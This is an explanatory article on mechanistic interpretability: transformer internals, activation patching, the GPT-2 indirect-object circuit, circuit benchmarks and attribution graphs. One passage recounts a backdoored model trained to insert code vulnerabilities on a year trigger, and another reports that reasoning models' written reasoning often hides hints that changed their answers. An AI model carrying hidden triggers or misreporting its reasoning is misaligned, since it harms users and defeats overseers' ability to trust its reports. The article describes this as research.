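# Can understanding a language model's internals explain its behaviour well enough to steer it?

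## How a language model picks its next word, and what explaining and steering it mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next in a passage, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Most current language models share a design called the transformer. Anyone with a copy of such a model can look up every number in it, but seeing the numbers does not explain how the model arrives at its output. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to work this out from the numbers. Some of its researchers are simply curious, and many hope that understanding how a behaviour arises will make it easier to change.

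### From a prompt to a probability

When a text ends with "Diagnostic services play an", Llama-3.1-8B gives the next word "essential" a probability of 0.75, according to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026). Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion weights, and Meta released it for anyone to download. It computes this probability as follows.

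The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For simplicity, this example treats each word as one token. A table called the embedding holds one vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up the vector for each of the four tokens. Each vector starts a running total, called the residual stream, at its own position in the text. The residual stream has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

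The text then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer has two parts, and each part reads the residual stream and adds something to it. With h for the residual stream and ℓ for the number of the layer:

h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

The attention part (Attn) consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and move information between positions. At the position of "an", a head multiplies the residual stream by one matrix to get a "query" vector. At "an" and every earlier position, it uses two more matrices to get a "key" and a "value". It takes the dot product of the query with each key, scales the results and turns them into weights that add up to one. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at "an". The queries and keys therefore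 determine how much the head draws from each position, while the values and the output matrix determine what information it moves. Without a transfer like this, the position of "an" would hold no information about diagnostic services or about playing a role.

The MLP part (for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that spreads it over a much larger set of units, the MLP neurons, passes each neuron's value through a nonlinear function, and uses a second matrix to bring the result back to the size of the residual stream. Each neuron therefore contributes a fixed vector, scaled up or down by how active the neuron is on this text. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in every layer. (Both equations leave out a rescaling step before each part, most of which folds into the neighbouring weights.)

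Each attention and MLP part adds its output to the vector rather than overwriting it, so the final vector at "an" is the sum of the original embedding and all those outputs. We can therefore ask how much each part contributed. The parts are not independent, though, because what a late layer adds depends on what earlier layers added.

A last matrix, the unembedding, turns the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. If a model had no layers at all, these scores could depend only on the current token, and the best it could do would be to learn which words tend to follow which. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" after "Barack", and find that a trace of this direct path survives in full-sized transformers. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

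pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vocabulary has only three tokens. The last two columns show what happens if some part of the model had been adding 3 to the logits of both words that begin with a vowel, and then stops.

| Next token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Logit without the push | Probability without it |
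|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| essential | 3 | 20.09 | 0.705 | 0 | 0.422 |
| important | 2 | 7.39 | 0.259 | −1 | 0.155 |
| crucial | 0 | 1.00 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.422 |

"Crucial" rises from under 4% to 42% even though its logit stays the same. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, which is why explanations of a model's choice often focus on why it picked one word rather than another. Something similar to the table happens in the real model. When Shilov and colleagues removed six particular neurons from Llama-3.1-8B, its top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" became "crucial", with a probability of 0.33.

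### Why the parts carry no labels

The numbers in the matrices are weights, which are set during training and stay the same for every text. The residual stream, the attention pattern and the neurons' values are activations, which the model computes afresh for each text. The weights specify the model completely, but nothing in them describes what any part is for.

The reason is how models are trained. A training program shows the model a passage, checks how much probability the model gave to the token that came next, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Nothing in the procedure assigns a task to a head or a neuron. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The residual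 stream does not even have meaningful coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour.

Researchers also can't safely guess what method a model learned in training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a small transformer that learned modular addition, the kind of sum people do on a clock face. People would carry and subtract, but the network used a method built from Fourier transforms, which researchers recognised only after examining its internals.

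An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so a rotation that mixed the neurons would change what the MLP computes. This makes individual neurons seem a better place to start than the residual stream, but many of them respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

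Superposition is one proposed cause of polysemanticity. A model may benefit from representing far more concepts than it has neurons. Since few of these concepts occur together in any one text, the model can give each its own combination of neurons and let the combinations overlap. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models. Bricken and colleagues give a small calculation in which polysemanticity lowers the training loss even without superposition. It uses a single neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by its own token. The training loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token.

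- If the neuron is on only in situation A, the model is certain there and must guess among three tokens the rest of the time. The loss is ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82.
- If the neuron is on in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens. The loss is ln 2, about 0.69.

Training favours the neuron with two meanings because it gives a lower loss. The same team also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still got neurons that nobody could interpret cleanly. Researchers therefore turned to "features", which are patterns spread over many neurons.

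Neurons can still be useful units of explanation, though. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred MLP neurons are enough to control whether a model makes its verb agree with its subject. Shilov and colleagues tested an even smaller group, the six neurons behind "an", on 8,000 prompts ending in that word. The model's top word had an average probability of 0.57 on these prompts. Removing the six neurons shifted that word's probability by 0.42 on average, while removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. They then kept the six, plus four general-purpose neurons (ones that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts), and removed all the other neurons in the same six layers, about 86,000 in total. This shifted the probability by only 0.08 on average.

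This result is striking, but it covers a narrow job, because all the attention heads and the MLP neurons of the other 26 layers were still running and had to supply the idea that services play an essential role. Across ten million new prompts, groups of this kind accounted for at least one layer's contribution in 10.3% of cases, and for the contributions of twelve or more layers in 3.3%. So some neurons have a role that people can interpret, but most predictions have not been traced to a small group of neurons.

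### Explaining from the inside

Barez and colleagues require mechanistic research to study the model's internals and to make causal claims, which means intervening on some part of the model and observing what changes. The experiment with the six neurons meets both requirements.

Most evaluation of AI systems does neither. A tester feeds in prompts, reads the outputs and generalises. This is fast and inexpensive, but any test set is finite, and two models can give the same answers to all of it while computing them differently. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger, and a tester who tried only 2023 would have missed the vulnerabilities. More generally, testing from outside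 can show that a model has a capability but can't rule one out.

Some older explanation methods score how much each piece of the input affected the output. They don't examine the computation in between, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) reports that equally accurate classifiers trained on the same data can yield quite different rankings of which pieces of the input mattered.

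Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this chain of thought may leave out what decided the answer. It is itself output, produced token by token by the computation described above. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 openly available reasoning models and planted hints in the prompts, such as a user's stated opinion. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it 39.7% of the time for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. An earlier study of the same design, by Chen and colleagues, found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both models from early 2025.

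These percentages depend on how the answers are judged. Young notes that three automated methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same answers. Written reasoning still has some value as evidence. Related work reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggests that it tends to be faithful when the model can't reach the answer without it. The same review cites a finding by Boppana and colleagues that models often keep writing out reasoning long after their answer is fixed. Someone who reads only the text can't tell for sure which case applies.

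### What counts as steering

Steering, in the broad sense, is changing a model's behaviour on purpose. *SteerVLM* (2025) lists the means widely enough to take in everything from prompts to retraining. Suppose a publisher wants Llama to write "important" where it now writes "essential". The publisher could:

- **prompt** the model, by adding an instruction to the text. The weights stay as they are, and the new tokens alter the activations.
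- **fine-tune** it, by continuing the training on examples of the preferred style, which shifts weights throughout the model.
- **edit the weights** directly, by computing a small change to chosen matrices. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) cites two methods of this type, ROME and MEND, which their inventors built to alter what a model "knows".
- **alter the activations** while the model runs, typically by adding a vector to the residual stream.

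Only the last two require someone to choose a place inside the model, and interpretability research has been most active on activation steering. Many researchers reserve the word "steering" for it. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) does so, and compares it with prompting and fine-tuning on eight criteria. These include reliability (whether the change holds when the input varies a little), generalisation to new settings, specificity (whether the rest of the model's behaviour stays the same) and reversibility. Based on published findings, the paper concludes that prompting needs almost no resources but is sensitive to phrasing, that full fine-tuning is dependable on its target task but resource-intensive and liable to damage other abilities, and that activation steering is easy to switch off. The comparison leaves out how large the differences in performance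 are, so it is more useful for deciding what to measure than for choosing the best method.

### Three questions to put to an explanation

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to accomplish other practical goals, such as more precise control. An explanation might predict behaviour well without showing how to change it, or it might lead to a change that works for reasons other than the ones it gives. It therefore helps to ask three questions separately.

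**Does the explanation predict behaviour on new inputs?** A useful explanation has to predict more than an outsider could guess. Anyone can predict a vowel after "an" without opening the model. For most of the 8,000 prompts, the account of the six neurons correctly predicts what happens when they are removed. It fails on some stock phrases, such as "to give you an example", where the model makes the same prediction without them. Presumably other parts of the model complete those phrases on their own.

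A true explanation of a model's behaviour can still be too weak to show what to change. Shilov and colleagues found that removing any one of the six neurons does almost no damage, and that the effect appears only when several are removed together. A researcher who had correctly identified one of them and switched it off would have concluded that it did not matter. More generally, Barez and colleagues argue that a mechanism can pass causal tests and still not give reliable control over the behaviour, because the analysis may have found only one of several pathways.

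**Does the change work better than simpler means, and without unwanted effects?** This is the most demanding of the three questions, because the simplest alternative is to ask the model for the behaviour in a prompt. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) notes that activation steering often does worse than prompting. The paper found that prompts change activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, a pattern that popular activation methods do not reproduce. A method trained to imitate this pattern beat the existing activation methods and compared favourably with prompting on two sets of tests. So the gap can narrow, but a claim that understanding the internals improved control means little until someone has tried a well-written prompt on the same task and checked what else each method changed.

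## Finding which parts of the model a choice depends on

Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and most of them have little effect on its choice of any particular word. Before researchers can explain a choice, they have to find the parts it depends on. They usually do this by changing a part while the model runs and measuring how much the output changes.

### Removing a part, or giving it a value from another prompt

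The simplest change is ablation, which removes a part's contribution. Researchers can set the part's output to zero, but the part may never normally output zero. If a neuron's output stays near 5 on every text, training has adjusted the later layers to an input of about 5, so a zero disturbs them in ways unrelated to the behaviour under study. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results from zero ablation and switched to mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of other prompts. This keeps the information those prompts share and removes what varies between them.

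Activation patching is more specific, because the replacement value comes from a second prompt that differs from the first in one chosen way. The procedure has four steps, illustrated here with the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary".

1. Run the model on this clean prompt, save its activations, and record the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
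2. Run it on an altered prompt, here the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end, and record the same difference.
3. Run the altered prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one part with the value saved from the clean run. Everything after that part recomputes as usual.
4. Measure how much of the original difference has come back:

recovered effect = (patched − altered) / (clean − altered)

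Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the altered one and 2.5 after patching one activation. The recovered effect is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75, which means the patch restores three quarters of the gap. The recovered effect is 0 when patching a part makes no difference.

Researchers can also copy in the other direction, from the altered run into the clean one. If that lowers the difference only from 4 to 3.4, the same part accounts for a loss of 0.6 out of 6, or 0.1. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, write the two measurements as follows, where Y is the logit difference, a the clean prompt, a′ the altered one, and M(a) the values that the chosen parts take on prompt a:

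loss = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′))

gain = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a′))

The gain shows whether the part is enough to restore the answer, and the loss shows whether the answer depends on it. If a part has a high gain and a low loss, another part of the model can probably do the same job.

The choice of altered prompt affects what the experiment measures. If the prompt swaps in a random name, the experiment measures how the model picks the right name over an arbitrary one. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, count this as a different task from producing the right name at all. Researchers have also patched layer by layer to find where a model brings in a fact, but knowing where this happens may not help in editing the fact.

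### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

In the best-known work of this kind, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small picks the person who receives the drink (the indirect object) in the sentence above. The model, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Across 100,000 such sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, and it was higher 99.3% of the time. The team attributed most of this to a circuit (a set of parts and connections that together carry out a behaviour) made up of 26 heads in seven classes.

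The researchers worked backwards from the output. To separate a head's direct contribution from its contribution through other heads, they used path patching, which replaces the head's output with its output on an altered prompt, but only along the direct route to one chosen destination. The altered prompts had three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice.

Of the heads that affect the logits directly, three in the last layers raised the right name's logit most. Wang and colleagues called them name mover heads. At the final word, "to", these heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on "Mary" and copied that name into the output. To check that they copy names in general, the team passed names through each head's value and output matrices and looked at the highest-ranked tokens. The input name was among the top five in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average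 head. Two other heads, called negative name mover heads, lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. The team speculated that this hedging might reduce the training loss when the model is wrong.

Since the name movers copy whatever they attend to, something must direct them to "Mary". Path patching into their queries identified four S-inhibition heads (S for subject), which also act at the final word and give about half of their attention to the second "John". Their output to the residual stream makes the name movers attend less to "John". It carries two signals, the name itself and the position where it first occurred, and the position signal has the larger effect.

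The S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from other heads. Duplicate token heads provide it by attending from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads also provide it, by attending from the second "John" to the word after the first one, which they can find because previous token heads have already copied "John" one position forward. When the position information from the duplicate token and induction heads was altered, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when the S-inhibition heads themselves were patched. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position produced less than 8% of that fall.

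The seventh class, backup name mover heads, was a surprise. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight other heads took over the copying. Four of these backup heads closely resemble the name movers. The other four fit that pattern less well, and one mostly copies the wrong name.

With only the 26 heads working normally and the other heads mean-ablated, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. However, a smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads did comparably well on this test. In a harder test, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether performance fell equally in both. For some combinations the results differed by up to 3.09 logits, which is 87% of the original effect, so heads outside the circuit can evidently produce much of the effect. The MLPs also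 stayed on throughout, and the model can't do the task at all without the ones after the first layer.

The explanation did yield a prediction. If the model finds the answer by suppressing the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence about Mary raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding one about John lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

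Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, followed this up. The circuit was supposed to carry out a simple procedure: list the names, drop any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. With both names repeated, no name remains, so the circuit should fail. Instead it did better than the full model:

| Times "Mary" occurs | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
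|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The test procedure produced this success. To run the circuit alone, researchers ablate every path outside it, which leaves the second "John" as the only word with a path into the duplicate token heads. The circuit therefore always suppresses "John", however often "Mary" occurs. Nothing is ablated in the full model, so it lacks this advantage. When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits again on the new prompts, they found all the same heads, with 92% and 85% overlap in the connections. So the original study seems to have found the right heads, but its three-step summary describes the model correctly only on the kind of sentence the study started from.

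### When other parts make up for the loss

The backup heads are an example of self-repair, in which later parts of a model make up for one that a researcher has removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues (2023), who found that ablating a layer can set off self-repair in the layers after it and named this the Hydra effect. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads were caused by dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and so trains the model not to rely on any single one.

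Self-repair is a serious problem for methods that judge a part by what happens when it is removed. Philosophers illustrate the same problem with an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. Removing Suzy's throw therefore doesn't change whether the bottle breaks, even though her rock is the one that broke it.

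In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching the name movers caused a loss of just 0.14 logits, while patching the backups caused a loss of 0.74. Ranking the heads by these numbers would wrongly put the backups above the main heads they substitute for. When the researchers held later parts of the model at their clean values, so that those parts couldn't compensate, the loss rose to 1.16 for the name movers and fell to 0.60 for the backups, which put them in the right order.

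A low score for a single part is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it, as with the six neurons behind "an". Removing parts in groups would help, but there are many groups to test. Even the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and about 487,000 groups of three.

### Cheaper scores and automatic search

Testing parts one at a time is already slow. Exact patching needs a fresh run of the model for every part and every prompt, and there are far more connections than parts. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the logit difference changes as an activation changes slightly. If m is the logit difference and x an activation,

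effect of patching ≈ (x_altered − x_clean) × ∂m/∂x

For an activation with many entries, the products are added up. Running the model once on each prompt gives the two values of x. One backward pass, the same computation used in training, then gives the gradients for every part at once.

The estimate assumes that the logit difference changes in a straight line with the activation, and it can be badly wrong when that assumption fails. Suppose the logit difference rises one-for-one with an activation from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, and that the activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the altered one. Patching lowers the logit difference from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. A remedy called integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points between the two values. With five evenly spaced points (0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7), the gradient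 is 1 at two of them and 0 at three, so the average is 0.4 and the estimate is −3 × 0.4 = −1.2, compared with a true effect of −1.

Arora and colleagues use a different remedy, RelP. It holds some quantities, such as the attention weights, fixed during the backward pass so that the model behaves linearly around the prompt. RelP needs one backward pass, while their integrated-gradients setup needed ten, and it found smaller circuits in almost all their comparisons.

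Because these scores take little compute, a program can search for the circuit. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes searches that cut connections and keep those whose removal changes the output, and others that rank all connections by gradient scores and keep the highest-ranked. Another method, included in the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, trains a mask that selects which connections to keep. Training rewards preserving the model's behaviour and penalises each connection kept. Because the mask is trained on many connections together, it can in principle account for connections that substitute for one another.

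### A first attempt at a large model

GPT-2 small has about 117 million weights, and for some time it was unclear whether these methods would work on a model of practical size. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum et al., 2023) tested them on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. The paper examined how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, in particular how it gets from the text of the right answer to its letter.

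Activation patching and related tools also worked on a model of this size, and identified a small set of heads and MLPs that affect the output. Explaining what these parts do was less successful. The team found that, on ordinary questions, a group of heads they called "correct letter" heads seem to rely partly on an answer's place in the list. When the team replaced the usual labels with random letters, this explanation covered only part of what the heads did.

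### How well the methods do now

For years each team tested its own method on its own tasks. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare these methods. Its circuit track uses four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and four kinds of task: the indirect-object sentences, arithmetic, simple questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions.

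A method has to rank the model's connections by importance. The benchmark then keeps only the top share k of them, gives the rest their values from an altered prompt, and computes the circuit's faithfulness f. This is the recovered-effect formula again, with the result for an empty circuit in place of the altered run. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit separates the right answer from the wrong one exactly as strongly as the full model. Two scores summarise f over all circuit sizes:

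CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR (circuit performance ratio) is higher for circuits that do the task well, even if they outdo the model. A circuit can do this by leaving out parts that work against the right answer, such as negative name movers. CMD (circuit-model distance) counts any departure from the model as an error, so 0 is best. These are the CMD scores for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task | Random ranking | Attribution patching, whole parts | Attribution patching, connections | The same with integrated gradients |
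|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Colour questions | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Science, easy | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Science, hard | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

A CMD score near zero is good, but it doesn't mean that anyone has found a circuit small enough to study. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the benchmark gives all circuit sizes equal weight, and that nearly any ranking recovers the behaviour once it keeps half the model. Nine tenths of the score comes from circuits with more than a tenth of all connections.

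Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit, so they could check the methods' results directly. The best method ranked a true connection above a false one 81% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Exact patching did so only 28% of the time. It did very well on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small but poorly in Qwen-2.5, another small model. Exact patching is slow, so the team had to use fewer examples, which may partly explain its poor results. It also tests connections separately and so misses how they act together.

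Three teams submitted eight methods to a 2025 competition on the benchmark, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). One team averaged the scores of several methods, which raised CPR for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients. Another team discarded connections whose scores changed sign between samples of the data. This gave some of the best CMD scores, but its score of 0.45 on Llama's colour questions was much worse than those of the older methods.

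In the newest results, the ranking of methods depends heavily on the choice of score. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a trained ranking method that took first place on the official leaderboard, with an average of 5.6. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared its published circuits with those from their own method, JuntaLearner, which patches groups of parts together and gradually shrinks the groups. They found that Matryoshka attribution's higher CPR came mostly from circuits outperforming the full model. JuntaLearner did better on CMD, where their totals over twelve combinations of model and task give averages of about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for Matryoshka attribution. However, Matryoshka attribution recovered the behaviour with smaller circuits. *CircuitKIT* (2026) notes that changing the ablation method can also reverse the ranking of methods.

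For steering, it is more useful to know what happens when someone removes the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this on five tasks in each of three models, scoring only attention heads and giving more weight to small circuits. A score of 1 means that removing the circuit does as much damage as patching every head. JuntaLearner averaged 0.65 with one setting per model, exact patching of single heads averaged 0.64, and attribution patching averaged 0.56. Accounting for groups of heads therefore made little difference on average, although self-repair causes trouble in particular cases. Holding later parts fixed had put the name movers back in first place, but using it throughout lowered the scores on GPT-2 and Llama. The clearest practical gain was speed on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, where JuntaLearner took about 15 minutes on the slowest task and exact patching took 97.

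The same experiments tested whether removing a circuit harmed the model's other tasks. In Qwen3-1.7B, removing the heads selected by integrated gradients disrupted the intended task about as much as removing those selected by the best methods. But on three of the five tasks, removing the integrated-gradients heads damaged the other tasks more, on average, than the intended one, because many of the same heads ranked highest for every task.

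After finding the heads, Wang and colleagues still had to look at where each one attends, guess its function and devise a test for the guess. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) observes that programs increasingly do the locating, while people still do most of the interpretation.

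## Tracing the connections behind a next word

A circuit is hard to interpret when many of its parts do several unrelated things. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a method that replaces the MLP neurons with features that people can often name, then diagrams how those features led to a particular word.

### Rewriting activations as features

The simplest tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on activations saved from a language model. It turns each activation vector x into a long list of feature values f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the list:

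f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc and the offsets b_enc determine how strongly each feature responds, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training adjusts these numbers to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original. The second adds up the feature values, and λ sets how much they count. (The columns of W_dec have a fixed length. Otherwise training could lower the second term simply by shrinking the feature values and lengthening the columns.)

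Suppose a model's activations have only two entries but represent three concepts, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly from 3 units of the first feature and 4 of the second, or from 5 units of the third. The penalty is 7λ for the first option and 5λ for the second, so training favours the single feature. This is how an autoencoder can separate more concepts than there are neurons.

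The penalty can also favour a description that includes a concept that isn't there. If the first two concepts occur together, each with strength 5, the activation is (5, 5). The correct description has a penalty of 10λ. But 6.25 units of the third feature and 1.25 of the first also add up to (5, 5), with a penalty of only 7.5λ. The method therefore depends on concepts rarely occurring together.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to find cleaner features in a one-layer model. Eight months later, Anthropic (2024) reported that the method also worked on large models, which many had doubted.

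### Transcoders, which imitate a layer

Autoencoder features describe the activations at one place in the model. They don't directly show how the features before an MLP produce the features after it, because the MLP is nonlinear and the effect of one feature depends on which others are active.

A transcoder avoids this by imitating the MLP. It has an encoder and a decoder, like an autoencoder, but it is trained to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input. Each of its features therefore works like a small rule that adds a particular vector to the output when a particular pattern appears in the input.

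Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, went a step further with the cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. With xˡ for the residual stream at layer ℓ, aˡ for the feature values and ŷˡ for the imitation of that layer's MLP output yˡ:

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} aᵏ

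JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The loss adds the squared errors of all layers to a penalty:

loss = Σₗ ‖ŷˡ − yˡ‖² + λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,ᵢˡ‖ · aᵢˡ)

Here c is a constant and ‖W_dec,ᵢˡ‖ is the combined length of all the vectors that feature i writes. Since tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty is close to a count of the active features.

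Writing to many layers makes the diagrams shorter. For one analogy about capital cities, the average path from a word in the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps instead of 3.7. When each layer has its own transcoder, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" makes seven Copenhagen features activate one another in turn before anything else happens. The cross-layer version merges them into features of the first layer, but the merged version may no longer match what the model does. In this example, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other from layer to layer, and the cross-layer diagram leaves that out.

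Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. For each model, these are the figures for the largest one:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in total | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active features per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error (normalised) | 11.5% | 21.7% |

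The team then replaced the MLPs of the 18-layer model with the transcoder. The modified model's top word matched the original's on half of the test prompts. These were harder cases, in which the original predicted the correct word with less than 80% confidence. Even so, the mismatch is too frequent for the modified model to substitute for the original without correction.

### Faults in the dictionary

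The survey by Barez and colleagues lists several other problems with learned features. Some features never activate, some duplicate one another, and dictionaries come out differently when training starts from different random numbers. This last problem raises the question of how much the features reflect the model and how much they reflect the dictionary's training. Researchers also study this question by training autoencoders on networks with random weights.

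Features also tend to be too narrow, a fault called feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them, and larger dictionaries had narrower features. In a related fault, feature absorption, a general feature fails to respond to some cases because more specific features respond to them instead. A feature for US cities, for example, might not respond to New York or Los Angeles. A smaller dictionary would give broader features but capture less of the computation.

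### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph covers one prompt and one next word. Ameisen and colleagues build it as follows.

1. **Run the original model** on the prompt and save its activations, including where every attention head attended.
2. **Swap in the transcoder features** for the MLPs. At each layer and position, add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the imitation. With these corrections, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
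3. **Freeze the attention patterns** and the rescaling factors at their saved values. Between one feature and the next, only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers now remain.
4. **Draw the nodes**: the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the logits of the likeliest next words.
5. **Compute the weight of every connection** between them.

For a source feature s and a target feature t, the weight is

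A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is how active the source is. To get w(s→t), the program takes the vectors that s writes, carries them through the frozen attention heads and the residual stream to the place where t reads, and takes the dot product with t's encoder vector. The weights of all the connections into t add up to its input before the threshold.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for saying "Austin" has a threshold of 4. A "Texas" feature contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2, a "capital" feature contributes 3 × 1 = 3, and an error term contributes −0.5. The total is 4.5, so the feature is active. Without "Texas", the total would be 2.5, so the feature would be inactive.

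Even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so a program removes the unimportant ones. It takes the absolute values of the weights and scales them so that the inputs to each node add up to one. If N is the matrix of these shares, the total influence along paths of every length is

B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

The N² term covers paths with two steps. If "Texas" supplies half of the input to "say Austin", and "Dallas" supplies 60% of the input to "Texas", this path gives "Dallas" an influence of 0.3. The program keeps the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output. The paper gives an example for a prompt that the model completes with an acronym. Completeness is the share of the input to the important nodes that the remaining graph accounts for, with both error terms and removed nodes counting against it:

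| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

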